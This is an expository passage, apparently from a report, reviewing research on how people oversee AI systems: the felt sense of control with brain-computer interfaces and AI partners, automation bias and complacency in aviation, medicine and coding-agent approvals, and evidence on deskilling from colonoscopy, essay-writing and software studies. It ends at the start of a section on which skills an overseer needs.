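Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic. In the two studies in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, each with 30 participants, people imagined a hand movement to make a robotic hand press a key. Those whose brain signals the decoder read more accurately felt more in control of the hand, although nobody had told them how accurate the decoding was. Caspar and colleagues take this as evidence against an earlier suggestion that the sense of agency over a brain-computer interface can be illusory.

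However, decoder accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in felt control in the first study and about a tenth in the second. The relationship is also compatible with Evans and colleagues' findings. A more accurate decoder moves the hand at the right moment more often, so participants could have judged their control by the results, without sensing anything about their own brain signals.

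Caspar and colleagues also compared the robotic hand with the participant's own. On average, participants judged the gap between keypress and tone to be about the same with either hand. This might suggest that they felt equally responsible for both, but the study had no condition in which a hand moved without the participant intending it. The researchers acknowledge that without such a comparison they can't show how strong the sense of agency was.

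An experienced user with an implant might be a better judge. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) studied a 27-year-old man with paralysed hands and electrodes in the part of the brain that controls hand movement. When he tried to move his right hand, a decoder identified the movement, and a sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce it. A screen hid his hand and showed a virtual one in its place. The experimenters sometimes made the real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of the movement the decoder had identified. He then said whether he had generated the movement.

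He almost always said yes when both hands moved correctly and no when both moved wrongly. When only one moved correctly, his answers varied with the phase of a brain rhythm (the point it had reached in its cycle) about a quarter of a second before the movement. That phase was also related to how early he judged his movements to have happened, which Bertoni and colleagues use as an indirect measure of agency.

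The sense of agency therefore can't be just a judgment about results, because this difference in his brain appeared before there were any results. But the difference didn't make his judgments more accurate. He could give opposite answers about two movements that had followed his command equally well, and the state of his brain beforehand partly predicted which answer he gave.

Bertoni and colleagues also tested 30 people without paralysis, who learned to close a virtual hand by imagining squeezing their own. In two thirds of the trials in the main experiment, the BCI was a sham. The computer closed the hand between 3 and 5.5 seconds after a start signal, regardless of the participant's brain activity. Participants rated their control at 5.75 out of 9 on average in the sham trials and 5.57 in the real ones. The similar averages prove little by themselves, because the experimenters had asked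 participants to use the whole scale and treat 5 as the midpoint. It is more telling that when the experimenters told participants about the sham afterwards, all of them said they hadn't been aware of it.

Wegner's theory fits this result well. The participants thought of closing the hand, the hand closed, and they knew of no other cause. The comparator model also helps explain why they were easier to fool than Ueda's participants, whose ratings fell under full automation. A joystick responds at once, so people know what to expect from it. The real BCI was a more extreme case of the problem with the tanker. It took several seconds to respond and its timing varied, so a hand that closed on the computer's schedule didn't seem unusual.

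In 2013, the philosopher Pim Haselager warned that users of brain-controlled devices may be wrong about whether they or the device did something, because brain signals are noisy and engineers build the devices to compensate for errors. Necessary Nina might apologise for a lurch that her wheelchair produced by itself, or sincerely deny one that she commanded. A court should treat either statement as weak evidence of where the movement came from.

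### When the shared action is a decision

A physician who signs an AI-drafted diagnosis knows that she signed it but may not know how much of the conclusion was hers. Most experiments on the sense of agency don't address this, though a few have studied people who share a choice with an artificial partner.

In the experiments by Le and colleagues, participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. They played either alone or with "Bobby", an artificial partner that had a smiling avatar and could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to step in on 30% of trials.

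The analysis covered only trials in which the participant acted, with 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second. With Bobby as a partner, average ratings of control fell from 69 to 63 out of 100 in the first experiment and from 72 to 62 in the second. When Bobby watched but couldn't intervene, ratings hardly changed. The possibility of Bobby acting made people feel less in control of circles they had stopped themselves.

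Binding was stronger when participants played with Bobby. Participants held down a key to reproduce the gap between the tone that followed their keypress and the circle's change of colour. Their estimates averaged 98% of the true gap when they played alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second experiment, the averages were 89% alone and 84% with Bobby. Le and colleagues suggest that being able to leave the job to Bobby made stopping the circle more of a choice, which strengthened the basic feeling of having caused something. When participants reflected on their control, they shared the responsibility with Bobby.

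The fall in ratings is much better established than the change in binding, for which the statistical evidence was weak even after Le and colleagues combined the two experiments. Limerick and colleagues describe an older experiment by Obhi and Hall that found no binding when people worked alongside a computer, even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves. Binding isn't a dependable sign of who was in control if it can disappear with one artificial partner and grow stronger with another.

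It is also unclear whether the lower ratings were a mistake. Each keypress stopped the circle just as effectively with Bobby there, but Bobby made some of the decisions over a series of trials, so participants who reported less control over the outcome may have been accurate.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators. They decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage, and worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI, or with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced their decisions. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but an indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. The basic feeling of causing something can therefore be stronger in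 the cases where an AI is influencing the choice.

The cadets' lower sense of responsibility was partly accurate, because the AI had affected their decisions. But a cadet can't know from a general feeling of being less responsible whether they would have refused a particular strike without the AI. The feeling could also make them less careful about refusing the next one.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that researchers have been measuring agency too late in the process. Most have studied control over outcomes, and some have studied control over bodily movements. Kong adds *decision-level agency*, the experience of forming and committing to a decision, even if no action follows. Kong considers deciding a mental action in itself, and thinks generative AI makes it urgent to study because AI can influence people before they decide.

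The physician's case shows why the levels need separate measures. She could truthfully give the highest rating for control over her signature and over what happens to the patient next, because nothing happens until she signs. But she could still have little control over the decision if she took both the diagnosis and the reasons for it from the draft.

She may also be worse at judging this than at judging a movement. The comparator model explains how the brain checks a movement against a prediction, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a conclusion. She would probably have to rely on the kind of inference Wegner described, and an AI's draft can easily mislead her. The diagnosis is in her mind before she signs and matches what she signs. She knows the AI was involved, but if she has forgotten which points came from the draft, her own reasoning may look like the only cause.

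Researchers could test whether physicians can tell how much of a diagnosis was their own by giving them the same cases with different AI suggestions. They could then compare how often the suggestions changed the diagnosis with how far the physicians felt they had reached it themselves. If those whose answers followed the AI felt just as independent as the others, asking physicians whether they had made up their own minds would be no safeguard.

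### What felt control can prove

Actual control depends on what would have happened if the person had done something else. In Ueda's task, at automation level a, holding the joystick 100 pixels further to the right would have put the cursor 100 × (1 − a) pixels further to the right, which is 10 pixels at 90% automation and none at 100%. But the sense of agency responds to what did happen, and when a person wants what the machine is about to do anyway, the result looks the same whether or not the person had any influence over it.

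People can therefore learn more about their control by trying something that the machine wouldn't do. Ueda's participants could have steered away from the bar on purpose, and the people with the sham BCI could have imagined nothing and watched whether the hand still closed. Participants have no reason to try this in an experiment like Evans's, where the aim is always to follow the arrow, and neither do most users of a helpful device.

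Losing the feeling of control is more informative than having it, at least with a device that responds quickly and predictably. If a joystick suddenly feels disconnected, the user has good reason to suspect that something has changed. With a slow or erratic device, both feelings are weak evidence. Some people felt in control of a cursor that moved randomly, and others felt they weren't controlling a cursor that was only delayed.

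Felt control still matters for oversight because it affects how people behave. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review evidence that people pay more attention to events they feel they control, and that the brain responds less strongly to errors when this feeling is weak. An overseer who feels little control may therefore become less engaged. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems, and they think the ethical problems of creating such illusions have to be weighed against benefits such as keeping the operator engaged. But operators also need to know when they can change the outcome. An operator with only the illusion of control may watch the screen carefully and still discover in an emergency that the joystick does nothing.

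## How often do people miss an AI adviser's mistakes?

Someone can feel in control of a decision and still miss an error. To find out how often this happens, researchers make a system fail on purpose and count how many failures people catch. In the experiments described here, people miss from less than a fifth to about four fifths of the failures. The share depends partly on what else they have to do at the time and on whether they could have reached an answer without the system.

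### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's record leaves out a drug allergy, and the physician prescribes the drug. She may never have opened the full record, because earlier summaries had always been fine. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it has been reliable. Or she may have opened the record, seen the allergy and decided that the AI would have mentioned it if it mattered. This is a case of *automation bias*, because she had the evidence in front of her and gave more weight to the system. (Many researchers use "automation bias" more broadly, for any error that comes from relying on a system too much, whether or not the person looked.)

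*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, also distinguishes errors by what the system did. In an *error of omission*, people fail to notice a problem because the system didn't detect it. In an *error of commission*, they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. People can make either error by not looking or by deferring.

| | Omission: the AI misses a problem | Commission: the AI gives wrong advice |
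|---|---|---|
| The physician doesn't look | The summary leaves out an allergy, and she never opens the record | The AI names the wrong disease, and she signs without reading the test results |
| The physician looks but defers | She sees the allergy and assumes that it would have been flagged if it mattered | She sees a test result that contradicts the diagnosis and explains it away |

Researchers can easily tell which column an error belongs in, but to identify the row, they need to know where the person looked. Even that may not be enough, because people sometimes look at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

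### What the flight simulators showed

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

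After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives average detection rates of 33% for the constant condition and 82% for the variable one. Some participants in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. People also seem to stop watching a system whose behaviour never changes.

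Parasuraman and colleagues then gave people the monitoring task alone. These people caught failures very efficiently, and varying the routine's reliability no longer made a difference. The people in the main experiment could therefore have spotted the failures, but they were busy with other tasks.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people would have missed the same events without automation. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes their experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a computerised aid. Skitka's report for NASA gives matching results and more procedural detail. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. The aid announced these events and told them what to press.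 The experimenters had warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and only one of them followed none.

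The aid was still useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. An employer who looked only at the total would see an improvement but miss that the aid had introduced errors that people working alone almost never made.

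On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94%. Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors, and those who felt that it took responsibility off them made more. These are only correlations, but they fit one of the explanations that Aviation Today reports, that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

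Professional pilots also failed a test of this kind. In simulated flights, the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire that they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Why experts are not immune

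Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains complacency and automation bias largely by attention. Someone with several tasks has reason to give the least attention to the one that seldom needs it. Each check that finds no error is another reason to check less often. If they notice a failure, they check more often for a while. Automation bias also involves attention, because people may glance at evidence that contradicts the automation without thinking about it.

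The review concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Expertise helps a pilot read a gauge, but not while the pilot is looking at something else. Experts may even be at a disadvantage, because they have often seen the system be right many more times than novices have. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

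Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Another of Skitka's experiments was somewhat more encouraging. Students who had learned about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The attentional account can explain the difference, because a wrong instruction gives people something to doubt, while an event that the aid misses gives them no reason to check.

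Attention less clearly explains why a physician would accept a wrong diagnosis when considering a single written case. She has no joystick or gauges to manage and can read everything on the page, so she may find the diagnosis convincing.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

The most direct test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

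Half of the participants received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants had to name three possible diagnoses, give the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. They could therefore earn some points for sound reasoning even if their final diagnosis was wrong.

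| | Unchanged advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model, are somewhat larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points between the group averages. All these figures are averages over six cases, only three of which contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The effect was probably larger for physicians who read the flawed advice, since some never consulted it.

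Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to the AI's errors after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether training helped, because every participant had been trained. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself, or harder if the researchers chose them to be plausible. Half of one group's cases contained an error, which should have made an attentive physician suspicious. A newer model would err less often, which would give its users less reason to be on guard.

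### Is it the AI, or would any bad advice do this?

In *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?*, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result resembles the ordinary effect of wrong information from any source. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a senior colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human, so it can't show that physicians deferred to the AI because it was an AI. It also had no group without advice, so we know that physicians with flawed advice did worse than those with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have alone.

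A better design would give physicians the same cases and the same wrong recommendations, but randomly attribute them to an AI or to an experienced colleague. Another group would receive no advice. The comparison of interest would be:

effect specific to AI = accuracy after a colleague's wrong advice − accuracy after the same wrong advice from an AI

Suppose physicians get 80% of the diagnoses right alone, 65% after wrong advice from a colleague and 60% after the same advice from an AI. The wrong advice itself would then lower accuracy by 15 points, and labeling it as AI advice would lower it by another 5. Researchers would also have to give both advisers the same track record, because it is reasonable to follow a more accurate source more often.

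This trial would have to be larger than the one by Qazi and colleagues, who planned for 25 physicians in each group to detect a difference of 8 points. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many people, or roughly 100 in each group. Swapping labels also wouldn't test whether an AI's distinctive way of writing has an effect, since both groups would read the same words. To test that, some physicians would need advice that a colleague had actually written.

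*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below the baseline.

The closest evidence for comparing AI and human advisers comes from the US military. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a realistic command exercise. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person who provided the same support for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

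After the cadets made a first choice, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with the robot adviser changed their answer, and so did 10 of the 21 with the human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

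The nearly identical rates support Zwaan and colleagues' objection only weakly, because with groups this small the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also has no correct answer, so the study measures how much advice sways people and can't show how often they miss a mistake. The study also had no group that answered the question again without advice. Some cadets may have changed their minds because the advice reminded them of a consideration they found important, rather than because they deferred to it.

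Their written explanations show little deference either. Several cadets with the robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and no more than 8% of the explanations at any point amounted to "I followed the adviser". Yet the group with the robot shifted their answers as much as the group with the human. If a supervisor had asked these cadets whether they had simply obeyed the machine, almost all of them would have said no.

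A physician who accepts an AI's mistake has missed the error, and whether they would have believed a colleague just as readily matters little to the patient. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians give AI special authority, correcting their view of AI might help. If they defer to any confident recommendation, they need a way to reach their own answer first.

### Mammograms, puzzles and permission requests

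*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study of mammograms in which Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

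| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored about the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would think they were equally good readers. The wrong suggestions showed how much the less experienced readers relied on the supposed AI. The correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so only part of the gap between the columns is harm from the wrong ones. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated.

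Outside medicine, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on short puzzles from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100. Many people think the answer is 100 minutes, but it is five. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers.

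In the first experiment, people who used the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. They treat AI as a "System 3" alongside the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2 of earlier psychology. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the university where they work, presents their view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments are weaker evidence for that claim because the assistant was available within the test itself. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether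 someone never thought about an answer or thought about it and found it convincing.

Surrender in this sense is not always foolish. Based on the first experiment's figures, having the assistant improves accuracy on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, which today's best models would easily exceed on such puzzles. A person who only wants correct answers may therefore do well to accept the AI's without much thought, but an overseer who does so is no longer doing their job.

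Software developers face a similar choice many times a day, when a coding agent asks permission to run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The high rate may reflect rubber-stamping, since developers usually have other work to do and see one harmless request after another, much as in Parasuraman's constant condition.

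But the approval rate doesn't measure how often developers missed a harmful request. The same 93% could come from developers who approved every harmless request and refused every harmful one, or from developers who clicked without reading, refused a few requests for unrelated reasons, and let every harmful one through. To tell these apart, a company would have to insert some harmful requests into a safe test environment and count the approvals. Even this would mostly measure errors of commission, not errors of omission such as overlooking a harmful side effect that the agent's request didn't mention.

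### What changes the rate

The more reliable an AI adviser is, the less likely people are to notice each mistake it makes. Total harm may still fall, because there are fewer mistakes to miss. Long use can also weaken the skills people need to catch those mistakes.

Workload is one of the best-supported reasons people miss mistakes, since Parasuraman's participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an output is hard to verify independently.

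People who form their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice have something to compare it with. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making up their minds. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

Fluency is a plausible factor, because a language model can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. Explanations are supposed to help people spot mistakes, but they don't do so consistently and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Other kinds of information may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral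 Nudges*, a follow-up trial, accuracy ratings beside the advice raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

Expertise gave the radiologists in Dratsch's study some protection but did little for the pilots with the false fire warning. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found a very strong protective effect of training (odds ratio 0.09). If junior residents went wrong in half of the cases, senior ones would go wrong in about 8%. The sample was small, and the residents read descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves, so the real effect could be much weaker. Expertise probably helps most when people use it to reach their own answer from the evidence, and less when they never look at the evidence.

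Less experienced people may also not know when they have been misled. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students worked through a case with a chatbot and couldn't reliably tell whether its influence was helpful or harmful. So they would have trouble learning from experience when to distrust it, unless someone told them the right answer afterwards.

Shaw and Nave tested whether modestly higher stakes make people more careful by paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done. People did better overall, but a wrong answer from the assistant still lowered their accuracy. Researchers can't ethically test the stakes that matter most, because that would mean letting an AI mislead a physician about a real patient. A physician with a real patient has more reason to check than a volunteer with a written case, but she may also have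 a full waiting room and an assistant that was right all week.

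## Does long use of an assistant weaken the ability to check it?

A complacent physician can still catch an assistant's mistake if something prompts her to look. But after years of letting the assistant read the evidence for her, she might no longer recognize the mistake even when she looks. This would be *deskilling*, the loss of a skill by leaving it to a machine. Engineers and psychologists worried about it long before language models existed.

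### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about computer-controlled industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators usually have to take over because something out of the ordinary has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal even though they now get less practice.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. The expert's sense of timing fades without use, so after a long spell of monitoring they may perform like a beginner. It also becomes harder to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

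Operators' knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, and they build that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

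Operators also have to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Researchers now call this knowledge *situation awareness*, which means perceiving and understanding what matters in one's surroundings. In the *out-of-the-loop problem*, people who only watch tend to lose this awareness and then perform badly when they suddenly have to act.

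Situation awareness is much easier to recover than skill. A good programmer who has lost track of what a coding agent did can catch up by reading the code, but extra reading time won't help a programmer who can no longer follow such code.

One of Bainbridge's ironies is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and it would be impossible even for an operator whose skills hadn't weakened from disuse.

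### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more than their users can read, and that constant requests for permission then lead to *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Tired or overloaded users take shortcuts. In a study of experienced developers by Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues, some treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each shortcut saves the user from looking for evidence and weighing it, but this is also the work that keeps their judgment in practice. As their skill declines, the next plan becomes harder to check and the shortcuts become more tempting. (Careless approvals may also affect how developers train later systems,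 which the next section covers.)

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. The volume is obvious to anyone who has watched an agent work. For approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on an engineering post by Anthropic. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code is consistent with fatigue, but a single figure can't show that people became less careful over time. The evidence that people take shortcuts is better, though some shortcuts are sensible. Running tests, for example, is a good way to check code if the tests cover what matters.

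Loss of skill is the most important step, because tired users can recover by resting. The evidence for this step is also weaker than the slogan implies. The main studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite for it are about people who used AI to do a task, few of whom had an oversight role. If people lose skill because they stop doing the task, overseeing an AI may not weaken the skills of someone who still does the task regularly.

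### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days.

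The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were similar, doctors found no adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found at least one. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

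But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests a busier schedule could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

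Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Differences between the patients may also have remained after the statistical adjustment. The study had no comparison centres without AI over the same months, so it can't separate the effect of the software from other changes that winter.

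The rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' rate before they had the software. A heavier caseload or a general loss of attention or skill could explain this, since either would affect examinations with and without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (Adenomas are one type of polyp, so the rates from the two countries are not directly comparable.)

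| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary. This would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits. A doctor who expects the software to flag things may search less actively on days when it is off, then search properly again once it is gone for good.

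The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The software gave them no measurable benefit while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention, and a tool people ignore is unlikely to weaken their skills. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, appraised nine main studies. Only the Polish study tested doctors' unassisted skill after they had used AI. The review calls that study's result a "signal", meaning a reason for further research and not an established effect.

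### Essays, conversations and code

Outside medicine, the most discussed study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which divided 54 people into three equal groups to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG over three sessions. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and the differences didn't entirely disappear. The researchers called this effect "cognitive debt".

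Only the fourth session bears on whether using an assistant has a lasting effect. Just 18 people took part in it, and some of them switched from no tools to ChatGPT rather than the reverse. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study as a whole needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study reports one result of the fourth session in opposite directions in different places, and doesn't make clear how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests.

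Stanković and colleagues think the results reflect how much attention participants paid, and see no strong evidence of a change in participants' ability to learn. People who used a search engine also relied on a tool, but they could quote their essays as well as people who used no tool. People would naturally remember less of a text they didn't fully write. This could still matter for oversight, because a physician who can't recall what is in a note she signed will find it hard to notice when a later note contradicts it.

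Mitchell and colleagues also cite a much larger study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, or to make value judgments or take actions that don't fit their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. Some later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

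Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents, many of which write software, so the problem was rarest in the kind of work that matters most to their argument.

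The study also wasn't designed to detect deskilling. It examined single conversations, so it couldn't follow anyone's abilities over time, and Sharma and colleagues say their concept concerns outcomes, not capacities. Their most useful finding for oversight is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. A company therefore can't rely on users' ratings to detect that their judgment is slipping.

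*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers. Those who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. The extra deletions could come from careful reviewers throwing out bad suggestions, or from developers cleaning up code they had accepted too quickly. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also followed professional engineers over time, but asked them how they thought their work had changed. Neither study tested whether developers became better or worse at finding faults.

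A team can also lose its shared understanding of a program while each member remains a good programmer. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a use of the term "cognitive debt" for this. The loss is closer to lost situation awareness than to deskilling, and the team could repair it by studying the code.

Students who rely on AI may never acquire some skills, so unlike an experienced physician who gets rusty, they may have no skill to go back to. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of operators.

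### Which skills does an overseer need?

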